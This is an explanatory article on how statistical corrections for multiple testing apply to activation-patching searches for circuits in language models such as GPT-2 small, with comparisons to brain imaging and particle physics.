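# Controlling false discoveries when searching for mechanisms inside AI models

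## How researchers look for mechanisms inside a model, and what a false finding is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic governed by millions or billions of numbers, which are set by an automatic training process. No engineer writes down which part does what, so researchers find out by experiment. They choose a behaviour, disturb one part of the network, and measure how much the behaviour changes. The result is a localization, a claim that a particular part or set of parts produces the behaviour. People want localizations so they can find and fix a model's errors or steer its output.

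Even a small network has tens of thousands of parts, and researchers score each one on a limited sample of inputs. When they test enough parts, some will score well by luck. Statistics has good tools for this problem, but those tools require a definition of a false finding, and that definition is not obvious for a neural network.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer in turn reads from this stream and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of simple units called neurons, processes each token separately.

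Interpretability researchers still use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, as a test network. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP containing 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can test. Components form a tree, with the model at the top, then the layers, then the heads and MLP in each layer, then the neurons in each MLP. A level is all the components at one degree of detail, such as all the heads.

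Researchers can also test connections between components. Every component adds its output to the same stream, so a later component can read from all the earlier ones. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counted 32,491 connections in one standard graph of GPT-2 small. With layers numbered from 0, a head in layer *b* can read from 1 + 13*b* sources: the token's starting numbers, plus the 12 heads and one MLP of every earlier layer. It reads each source through three separate inputs (query, key and value). With 12 heads per layer, this gives 31,320 connections into heads across the 12 layers. The MLPs, which also read from the heads of their own layer, add 1,014, and the final output adds 157. Because a connection joins two components, its place in the tree is a matter of convention. It can go under the component that receives it, for instance.

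Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often test sparse autoencoder features instead. These are directions in the model's activity that an auxiliary network learns, and people often read them as concepts. The number of features isn't fixed, because the researcher chooses the size of the auxiliary network. Each neuron or feature can also be tested separately at every token position, which multiplies the count. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) put the number of testable neurons in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, at 2.7 billion for one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

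### Patching a component

The natural next word in the prompt (input text) "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object, and GPT-2 small favours it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on sentences like this one, made by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A logit is the raw score that a language model assigns to a candidate next token, and the paper measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, this logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

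To find out which heads produce that 3.56, researchers use activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original sentence, and the researcher stores every component's activity. The corrupted run uses a sentence with one detail changed. For this task, Zhang and Nanda swap the second "John" for "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The patched run uses the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activity with its stored value from the clean run. If the output shifts back towards "Mary", that component carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

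The usual score expresses the swing as a share of the whole distance between the clean and corrupted runs, with LD for logit difference:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean run, −3.5 on the corrupted run and −1.4 on the patched run. The patch has moved the logit difference by 2.1 of the 7 points between the corrupted and clean runs, a recovery of 0.3. A recovery of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and 1 means it restored everything. Recovery can also be negative, because some components lower the correct name's logit. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small.

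Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting corrupted activity into a clean run, and the two directions can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two heads. If either head is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, while restoring either one brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one has no effect. So a head can look irrelevant merely because the researcher patched in the less informative direction.

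A separate run for each component becomes expensive in a large model. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output score would change if a component's activity changed slightly:

estimated effect = (activity on the other prompt − activity on this prompt) × gradient on this prompt

(Activity is a list of numbers, so the multiplication is done entry by entry and the products are added.) Two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, cover every component for a given pair of prompts. The estimate assumes that effects grow linearly, and Kramár and colleagues found two situations where this assumption hides components that matter. An attention weight already close to its maximum barely responds to a small change, even though a full patch would move it a lot. And where a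 component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can reduce the estimate to almost nothing. They advise ranking components by the estimate and then running real patches on the top of the list. This removes approximation errors in those components' estimates, but if the real patches use the same prompts, it doesn't correct for luck in the choice of prompts.

### Circuits, and how a search usually goes

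A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with carrying out a task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the indirect-object task. In their account, one group of heads detects that "John" occurs twice. A second group, the S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John), uses that signal to make later heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

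They checked the proposal by running the circuit on its own. They replaced the activity of the heads outside it with an average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the answer and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. Faithfulness is how closely such a run matches the full model. The circuit's average logit difference fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of full performance.

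That is a good score, but faithfulness turned out to be a weak test, because a smaller circuit that left out two of the groups of heads scored about as well. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that normally contribute little took over the copying.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reviewed several projects and found a common routine for finding circuits. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts and a score, and decide how finely to divide the network. They patch many times, discarding parts that don't seem to matter, then repeat the cycle with slightly different prompts or finer divisions until the explanation satisfies them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches and moving to finer ones.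 On the indirect-object task, for example, a researcher might first patch the residual stream layer by layer, notice that the effect builds up between layers 7 and 10, patch the 48 heads in those layers, keep the few with large scores, and finish with individual neurons, features or connections nearby. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, notes that in research practice one experiment sweeps over layers, positions and prompt pairs.

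At each stage, researchers need a rule for what counts as a hit, usually a cut-off on the size of the effect. The automated method of Conmy and colleagues deletes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold that the user sets. When applied to the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's effect.

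The standard deviation in Zhang and Nanda's rule measures spread between heads, not uncertainty from prompts, even though the rule resembles a statistical test. The rule has no stated error rate, and if the 144 effects followed a bell curve, six or seven heads would exceed the threshold whatever the effects meant. In practice, the rule did fairly well on the indirect-object task. All the heads it selected belonged to the published circuit, although it found only one of the three name-mover heads when logit difference was the score.

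### P-values and corrections for many tests

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, a precise statement that the effect of interest is absent. For a head, the null hypothesis might be that patching it has no effect on average. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as those observed. A researcher who rejects the null whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will, on average, wrongly reject at most 5% of true nulls.

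The same network with the same prompt and the same patch gives the same output every time, so in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) attributes the randomness to the sampling of prompts. The prompts in an experiment are drawn from a population, such as all the sentences that the 15 templates can generate, and the goal is to estimate the average effect over that population.

If a researcher runs ten independent tests at the 5% level and all ten null hypotheses are true, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This chance is called the familywise error rate, where a family is the set of hypotheses the researcher considers together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a famous demonstration that taught neuroscientists its importance. In 2009 a research team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people,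 and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The team had deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons.

The simplest such correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at or below the result. This keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5% regardless of how the tests depend on one another. That matters here because heads tested on the same prompts are affected by the same chance variation in those prompts. But the correction is strict, with a threshold of about 0.00035 for GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 0.0000015 for its 32,491 connections.

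A less strict goal is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of discoveries that are false, where the share counts as zero if there are no discoveries. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th one with a limit of *k* × 0.05/*m*. It then finds the largest *k* at which the p-value is at or below its limit, and rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values, even any whose p-values are above their own limits.

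Suppose that a researcher tests ten heads and gets these results:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | all three rules |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | all three rules |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 | uncorrected, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 | uncorrected, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.025 | uncorrected only |
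| 6 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.030 | none |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.035 | none |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.040 | none |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.045 | none |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.050 | none |

Uncorrected testing at 0.05 keeps five heads, Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four and Bonferroni keeps two. The right choice depends on how the results will be used. If the four heads are a shortlist for further experiments, one false positive among them does little harm, and controlling the false discovery rate is sensible. If someone plans to announce that a particular head produces a behaviour, controlling the familywise error rate is more appropriate.

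The FDR is an average over imagined repetitions of the whole study, so controlling it at 5% does not guarantee that at most 5% of these four heads are false discoveries. If all ten nulls were true, every discovery would be false and the FDR would equal the familywise error rate. The usual proof that Benjamini–Hochberg controls the FDR requires tests that are independent or positively related in a certain technical sense. Tests on heads that compensate for one another, or have opposing outputs, may not meet that condition.

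### What "false" can mean

All of this arithmetic assumes that a null hypothesis has been chosen. The textbook choice, an effect of exactly zero, works badly for neural networks. Replacing a head's output changes the downstream activations and the logits, even if only in the fourth decimal place. For the average effect to be exactly zero, these changes would have to cancel perfectly over the whole population of prompts. Nearly every replacement therefore has some average effect. There are a few exceptions. For example, when two prompts differ only at the second name, the activations at earlier tokens are identical on both, so patching them does nothing.

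So the result of a test against zero depends mostly on how many prompts the researcher ran. Suppose a head has a true average recovery of 0.002, far too small to matter, and a standard deviation of 0.05 from prompt to prompt. If the sample average matches the true one, 500 prompts give a p-value of about 0.37. With 10,000 prompts, the p-value drops to about 0.00006, low enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction over all 144 heads. Templates can produce prompts with little effort, and with enough of them nearly every head becomes a "discovery". Correcting for multiple testing won't help, because the zero-effect nulls are false.

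The remedy is to test a minimum-effect null hypothesis, which says that the average effect over the prompt population is no larger than some stated size. A localization is false if the component's true average effect is at or below that size. Asiaee's framework comes close to this. It limits each prompt's recovery to the range from 0 to 1 and certifies a claim only when a lower confidence bound on the average reaches a chosen value. For scores in that range, Hoeffding's inequality also gives a valid, conservative p-value of exp(−2*n*(*r* − *r*₀)²) when *n* prompts have an average recovery *r* above the minimum *r*₀. With a minimum of 0.10 and an observed average of 0.15, the p-value is 0.08 for 500 prompts and 0.007 for 1,000.

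Two choices in this recipe are questionable. The first is cutting scores off at zero, which discards negative effects. A head that recovers +0.1 on half the prompts and −0.1 on the other half has a true average of zero but a trimmed average of 0.05. The second is the minimum effect size, which is a judgement with no agreed value in the field. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that usually many components contribute a little each and no single one is decisive. Wang and colleagues kept heads with small measured contributions in their circuit, requiring only that each contribution be nontrivial, and every head in the circuit could shift the logit difference by at least 1%. A stricter minimum might have excluded some of them. The claim also covers only the stated population, so an average over 15 templates is not evidence about English in general.

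A large, stable effect can still be a false finding in another sense, because the same search might have found something equally impressive in a system that lacks the mechanism. The null hypothesis is that the finding is no stronger than in such a comparison system, or computational null, for example the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the test. A researcher builds *B* comparison systems, runs the whole search on each one, and counts how many produce a score at least as high as the real model's. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by *B* + 1. With 100 comparison systems, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, which is too large to pass the Bonferroni correction even in the ten-head example. For 144 heads, a researcher would need at least 2,879 comparison systems. The choice of comparison system also matters, because shuffling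 the labels in a dataset and scrambling a network's weights remove different things.

In both of these cases, a false localization is one whose stated null hypothesis is true, so error rates apply directly. The remaining sense of "false" is harder to apply, because a finding may pass every test while an incompatible explanation fits the evidence equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute "exclusive or" (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). They then listed all its possible circuits and found that 85 reproduced the behaviour perfectly.

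*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of how this can happen. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A alone, B alone, and the two together are all perfectly faithful circuits. Testing more prompts cannot distinguish the three, and a preference for small circuits cannot decide between A and B, which are interchangeable. An extra intervention can help. If A is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. The right intervention is rarely so obvious in real networks, and Mahale found that switching between defensible search settings can produce nearly disjoint circuits.

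Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that, for idealised connections, the same ambiguity affects ordinary patching of one head at a time. The number *a* represents the output of an earlier head, and *b* represents the output of a later one. If the researcher patches the earlier head, the later one recomputes its output, in the simplest case as *b* = *ma* + *c*. If the researcher patches the later head, the earlier one stays at its clean value *a*₀. The product (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*) is therefore zero in both experiments. Adding any nonzero multiple of this product to a correct theory of how the heads affect the model's output gives a theory that fits all the single-head data just as well but makes different predictions for what happens when both heads change.

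Kadu and colleagues then tested whether this matters for the indirect-object circuit by running the joint interventions that single-head patching omits. They held the name-mover head's output fixed and changed an S-inhibition head. In the median run, the name mover's effect shifted by 2.62% of its usual size. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its size criteria in all eight templates. The single-head measurements therefore seem to hold under joint intervention for this pair of heads. Kadu and colleagues still treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads remains unresolved.

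## How searching at several levels multiplies false findings

Suppose that none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small affects a certain behaviour, and a researcher tests every head at the 5% level. On average, the researcher will get 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 false findings. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or about 0.999. Testing the model's 32,491 connections in the same way would produce about 1,625 false findings on average.

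Even when some components have real effects, many of the findings can be false. Suppose 26 of the heads matter, as in the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the indirect-object task, and the tests find all 26. The other 118 heads still add 5.9 false findings on average, so about 18% of the list is false. The false share is likely to be higher for connections, because a smaller proportion of them is likely to matter. If 500 connections are real and the tests find every one, the tests also produce about 1,600 false findings, which make up three-quarters of the list. With a minimum-effect null hypothesis, these counts of false findings are upper limits, because a component whose effect is well below the minimum passes less than 5% of the time.

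Correcting for multiple tests can eliminate most of the apparent findings. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) ran 60 tests of how edits to a prompt relate to a model's accuracy. Eleven were significant at the 5% level, when about three would be expected by chance, and only two remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists multiple-testing methods for validating circuits inside models among those statisticians could still develop.

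### Correlated components

Tests that share prompts aren't independent, since an unusual batch of prompts can raise many scores together. This makes false findings cluster but doesn't change their average number, because averages add up whether or not the events are related. If all 144 scores were perfectly correlated, a researcher would get 144 false findings 5% of the time and none otherwise, which still averages 7.2. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of heads, the chance of at least one false finding is 0.61, compared with 0.999 with independent tests. Studies with at least one false finding would have about 12 on average.

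Positive correlation between tests makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than it needs to be, as Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) note for particle physics in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*. It also makes a dozen attention heads passing together weaker evidence than it looks, because one unlucky sample of prompts could have made them all pass.

### Choosing a layer, then testing its heads

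Picking the most promising layer and testing only its heads cuts the number of tests from 144 to 12. But using the same prompts for both steps raises the false-positive rate of each remaining test.

A simple model gives the size of the increase. In it, as before, no head has an effect. Each head's score is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and a head passes if it scores above 1.645, which happens 5% of the time. A layer's score is the sum of its 12 head scores divided by √12, which makes it standard normal too. The researcher picks the layer with the highest score.

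If a layer's score is *s*, its heads have an average score of *s*/√12, and each head varies around that average with variance 11/12. The winning layer's score is the highest of 12 independent standard normal draws, which is 1.63 on average. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) uses the average of the highest of *N* such draws to calculate how far the winner of a noisy contest is overrated. Heads in the winning layer therefore have a mean score of 1.63/√12 = 0.47 instead of 0. The winning score has a variance of about 0.32, which adds 0.32/12 to each head's variance and brings it to 0.94, a standard deviation of 0.97. The chance that a head passes is then the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds (1.645 − 0.47)/0.97 = 1.21, which is about 0.11.

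So each test has more than twice its nominal error rate, because the layer was chosen partly for heads that scored high by chance on these prompts. In a layer fixed in advance, the chance of at least one false finding among the 12 heads is 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. In the chosen layer, it is about 0.76 if the heads are treated as independent. The exact figure is slightly higher, about 0.81, because the heads' scores have a fixed total once the layer's score is known. A higher score for one head means lower scores for the others, so the false findings are spread over more searches.

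A Bonferroni correction for only the 12 heads tested, with a threshold of 0.05/12, still leaves about a 0.15 chance of a false head in the chosen layer. A threshold of 0.05/144 keeps that chance below 0.05 because it corrects for every head the search could have reached. Scoring the heads on fresh prompts also removes the inflation. Without any correction, the chance of a false positive is then 0.05 for each head and 0.46 for at least one head in the layer.

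The model overstates the risk of false findings in one respect, because a real layer's score also reflects its MLP and the interactions between heads, which weakens the link between the chance errors in the layer's score and in its heads' scores. It understates the risk when a researcher picks the layer containing the single best-looking head, since that choice gives no protection and the chance of a false finding returns to 0.999. Selection raises the next score by the expected value of the highest draw times the correlation between the two scores' errors. If a researcher picks the best of 144 heads and then tests a finer part whose error has a correlation of 0.6 with the head's, that part passes an uncorrected 5% test about 47% of the time.

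### Choosing which level to report

A researcher who has searched several levels can also decide afterwards which one to write about, reporting that layer 9 matters if no single head stands out, or picking a head, a neuron or a connection if the layers look alike. If the researcher searches all four levels and controls the familywise error rate at 5% within each, the chance of at least one false finding can be as high as 20%. It is about 19% if the levels are independent. Real levels overlap, so the chance will often be lower, but the correction still has to count every level searched. For GPT-2 small, that means 69,511 tests instead of the 144 for heads alone, and a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0000007.

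The choice of level can also change a circuit's score even when chance plays no part. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small language models that had to copy a token from earlier in the text. They scored each circuit twice, once with only the connections the search had selected and once with every outgoing connection of any component where a selected connection starts. The second method is common, but it includes many connections the search had rejected, and it raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

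### The winner's exaggerated effect

Researchers usually report the size of an effect as well as its location, and the measured effect of a selected component is too large on average. A head can rank first because its true effect is the largest or because noise raised its measurement, and usually both contribute. Suppose all 144 heads have a true recovery of 0.02, and the researcher measures each on 100 prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts. The standard error, the typical error of each average, is 0.3/√100 = 0.03. The highest of 144 independent standard normal draws averages about 2.63, so the top-ranked head will show a recovery of roughly 0.02 + 2.63 × 0.03 = 0.10, five times its true value.

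The exaggeration is smaller when the heads' true recoveries differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for candidate changes to an AI system that also applies to heads. The expected overstatement is the product of the standard deviation of the measured scores, the share of their variance that is noise, and the same expected maximum. If the true recoveries also have a standard deviation of 0.03, half the variance is noise, and the overstatement falls from 0.08 to about 0.06. If one head is far better than the rest, the overstatement almost disappears. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found the same pattern in simulated experiments on competing treatments, where the uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed widely. Published claims about a dominant head should therefore be less exaggerated than claims about one of many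 heads with similar scores.

Selecting components by a significance threshold also exaggerates their effects, even when the components aren't compared with each other. The size of the exaggeration depends on the test's power, the chance that it detects a real effect. At a power of 0.13, significant estimates are on average about 2.9 times too large, according to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020). Stricter thresholds reduce power, so they can increase the exaggeration, as *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out. If a head whose true effect equals one standard error passes a one-sided test at 0.05, its measured effect averages 2.2 times the true one. If it passes after a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads, the average is 3.7 times. The correction limits false findings, but the sizes of the effects that pass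 it need to be estimated separately.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with brain scans, which measure activity in about 100,000 small volumes called voxels. Circular analysis, or "double dipping", means using the same data to select voxels and then to test them. This is a different fault from the missing correction in the dead-salmon scan. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined all 134 functional brain-scan papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). They didn't conclude that those papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

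The bias from selecting and testing on the same data can be very large. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all their data to select voxels that responded differently under different conditions. They then split the data into halves, trained a simple classifier on one and tested it on the other. The classifier appeared to identify both the kind of picture a person was viewing and the task the person was doing, with over 90% accuracy. Random numbers put through the same steps gave equivalent results. When they selected voxels from the training half only, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of picture, which was still significant. The original analysis could not distinguish the task result, which was an artefact, from the picture result, which was real but inflated.

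Their second demonstration is closer to picking a layer and then testing its heads. They simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper familywise correction, and then used the same data to compare A with B inside it. The true difference was zero, but a test at the 5% level found a difference in 20 of 100 simulations. The first stage correctly found an active region, but it favoured voxels that happened to be high under A, and the familywise correction did not protect the second test from that bias.

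### The look-elsewhere effect in physics

Particle physicists search for new particles by looking for a bump in a graph of collision energies, often without knowing where it should appear. A bump that is very unlikely to arise by chance at one particular mass may be fairly likely to arise somewhere on the graph, which is called the look-elsewhere effect. *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) compares it to finding four queens in a hand of 13 cards. The probability is 0.0026, but four kings or four jacks would have been just as surprising, and the player chose queens after seeing the hand.

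Physicists measure the look-elsewhere effect with a trial factor, the probability of a bump at least as large as the observed one appearing by chance anywhere in the search, divided by the probability of one appearing at the observed place. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, developed a fast way to estimate this factor. For the Higgs boson, Grosso and colleagues put it at about 100. The evidence remained strong after the correction, dropping from 5.9 to 5.1 standard deviations.

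In 2015 the ATLAS experiment at CERN saw another bump, an excess of photon pairs with a combined mass near 750 GeV. ATLAS's *High-mass di-photon resonances* (2016) reports that random variation had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing such an excess at that mass, but about a 1 in 50 chance of producing one somewhere among all the masses and widths searched. The excess was absent from the 2016 data, a sample four times as large. By then physicists had written some 500 papers trying to explain it, according to Commissariat's *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (2016).

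Defining "elsewhere" takes some judgement, because it could mean one graph, all of an experiment's graphs or all of a field's. Grosso and colleagues recount a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would produce several bumps of four standard deviations among them. Physicists responded by adopting a convention of requiring five standard deviations for a discovery. One scan of GPT-2 small's connections involves about a third as many tests as Rosenfeld's 100,000 bumps, enough to expect one chance result of four standard deviations if the test scores are normally distributed. Interpretability researchers have no comparable convention, and readers usually can't tell how many layers, prompts and metrics a team tried before the published search.

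### Running more prompts

Running more prompts solves only part of the problem. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves every standard error, and so halves the winner's exaggeration when the heads are equally good. It also separates components that clear a minimum effect from those that fall well short. But a component whose true effect is exactly the null value will still pass a 5% test 5% of the time, whether the researcher uses 100 prompts or 100,000. The figure of 0.11 for the chosen layer also doesn't depend on the number of prompts, as long as the researcher uses the same ones for both steps.

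The cost of precise estimates is easy to calculate for scores between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's bound, the probability that an average over *n* prompts is off by more than *ε* is at most 2exp(−2*nε*²). For *K* components, the probability that any average is off by that much is at most *K* times as large. Keeping it below *δ* requires

*n* ≥ ln(2*K*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Asiaee gives this formula for a single effect, and suggests dividing *δ* by *K* when a researcher scans *K* components. With *ε* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.05, the requirements are:

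| Effects estimated jointly | Prompts for each | Patched runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 738 |
| 144 heads | 1,732 | about 249,000 |
| 32,491 connections | 2,816 | about 91 million |

The correction adds relatively little computation, because the number of prompts grows only with the logarithm of the number of components. Going from one effect to 32,491 multiplies the prompts for each by less than four. Most of the computation comes from the number of components, which can share the same prompts but each need their own patched run on every prompt. Even without any correction, the connections would take 24 million runs. A precision of 0.05 is also coarse when many components contribute only a percent or two, and a precision of 0.01 would multiply every prompt and run count by 25. Hoeffding's bound is conservative, and methods that adapt to the observed variance can need far fewer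 prompts, but they still require separate runs for each component. Researchers therefore narrow their searches or first rank components by attribution patching, but narrowing brings back the selection problem.

Other errors, such as those from the choice of settings, remain however many prompts a researcher runs. Mahale ran circuit searches on the indirect-object task under thousands of defensible combinations of settings and summarised each circuit in a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late ones. Holding the random sample of prompts fixed reduced the disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points, while holding the evaluation metric fixed reduced it by 14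 points. The searches still carried some information, since circuits of equal size disagreed less often than random ones (27% against 42%).

A metric can also rank a worse circuit above a better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same search method. Depending on the method, a standard faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs. Using more prompts would make the score more precise, but no better at identifying the better circuit.

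Finally, new prompts may not contain much new information. Researchers often generate them from a few templates, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier evidence that circuits can change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. If the claim is about sentences of this kind in general, prompts from one template are not independent evidence. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the same mistake in experiments that count repeated measurements of one subject as if they came from many. Suppose a researcher has 15 templates with 100 prompts each, and scores within a template have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula that Arbuzov applies to judges with shared biases, each template is equivalent to 100/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 9 independent prompts. The 1,500 prompts are then equivalent to about 138, and the researcher can raise that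 above 150 only by adding templates, not by putting more names into the existing ones. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of attention heads during training, ranked its heads on one set of prompts and then measured their effect on others with different names and templates.

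## Procedures for testing components arranged in a tree

Narrowing a search from layers to heads saves computation, but chance results at the first stage affect the second. Several procedures account for this by setting each component's threshold according to its place in the tree or the results above it. Statisticians developed them mainly for genetics and brain imaging, where researchers test a stretch of DNA before its individual variants, or a region of the brain before its voxels.

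### An example with 12 layers and 144 heads

Suppose a researcher patches every head in GPT-2 small on the same prompts, leaves the MLPs aside, and gets these invented p-values:

| Layer | Small p-values among its 12 heads | p-value for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0001, 0.0009, 0.0019, 0.0026, 0.0033 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.0005, 0.0006, 0.0020 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0144 |
| The other nine | none | all above 0.1 |

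The remaining 135 heads have p-values of 0.01 or more, spread out about as chance would spread them.

The last column comes from Simes' method, published in 1986, which combines the p-values of a group's members into one p-value for the group. It sorts the *k* p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the *j*-th one by *k*/*j*, and takes the smallest result. For layer 10, the first three products are 0.0005 × 12 = 0.0060, 0.0006 × 6 = 0.0036 and 0.0020 × 4 = 0.0080. The smallest of all 12 products is 0.0036, so that is the layer's p-value. It is lower than the 0.0060 obtained from the smallest p-value alone because the second p-value is nearly as small.

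*The p-filter* (Barber and Ramdas, 2015) notes that a group's Simes p-value is the lowest target false discovery rate at which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would reject at least one of the group's members. Both methods assume independent or positively related p-values. Multiplying a Simes p-value by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*k* makes it valid under any dependence. For 12 heads that factor is 3.10, which raises layer 10's p-value to 0.011.

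### Combining heads or patching the whole layer

A layer's Simes p-value tests the null hypothesis that none of its 12 heads has an effect above the minimum, so rejecting it means concluding that at least one does. But the researcher has to patch all 144 heads before testing any layer, so the tree saves no computation.

The alternative is to patch the whole layer at once and calculate a p-value from the result. This takes 12 patched runs per prompt, plus 24 for the heads if two layers pass, instead of 144. But it tests a different null hypothesis, that replacing the layer's entire output has no effect above the minimum. The patch also replaces the layer's MLP, and a layer can show an effect when no single head does, or show no effect when some heads do. A researcher may therefore select a layer and find nothing among its heads, and will never test a head whose layer showed no effect.

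### Meinshausen's procedure for the familywise error rate

Meinshausen (2008), in *Hierarchical testing of variable importance*, introduced a top-down procedure that controls the familywise error rate across all levels together. Each group's threshold is 0.05 times its share of the heads. In a network with 12 layers of 12 heads, the procedure first tests the whole network at 0.05. If that test rejects the null hypothesis, it tests each layer at 0.05/12, or 0.0042. It then tests individual heads at 0.05/144, or 0.00035, but only in layers where the null hypothesis was rejected. Renaux, Buzdugan and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical inference for genome-wide association studies*, describe the same rule as an adjustment to the p-value, which they multiply by the total number of items and divide by the number in the group. A group's final p-value is the largest adjusted value among itself and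 all the groups that contain it.

Testing from the top of the tree down preserves the guarantee even though the correction at each level counts only the tests at that level. The first false finding on any path down the tree must be the highest group on that path whose null hypothesis is true. The chance of rejecting that group is at most 0.05 times its share of the heads. No head belongs to two of these highest groups, so their shares add up to at most 1 and the chance of any false finding is at most 0.05. Each test must have a valid p-value, but the tests can depend on one another in any way. The guarantee also holds when the researcher patches whole layers.

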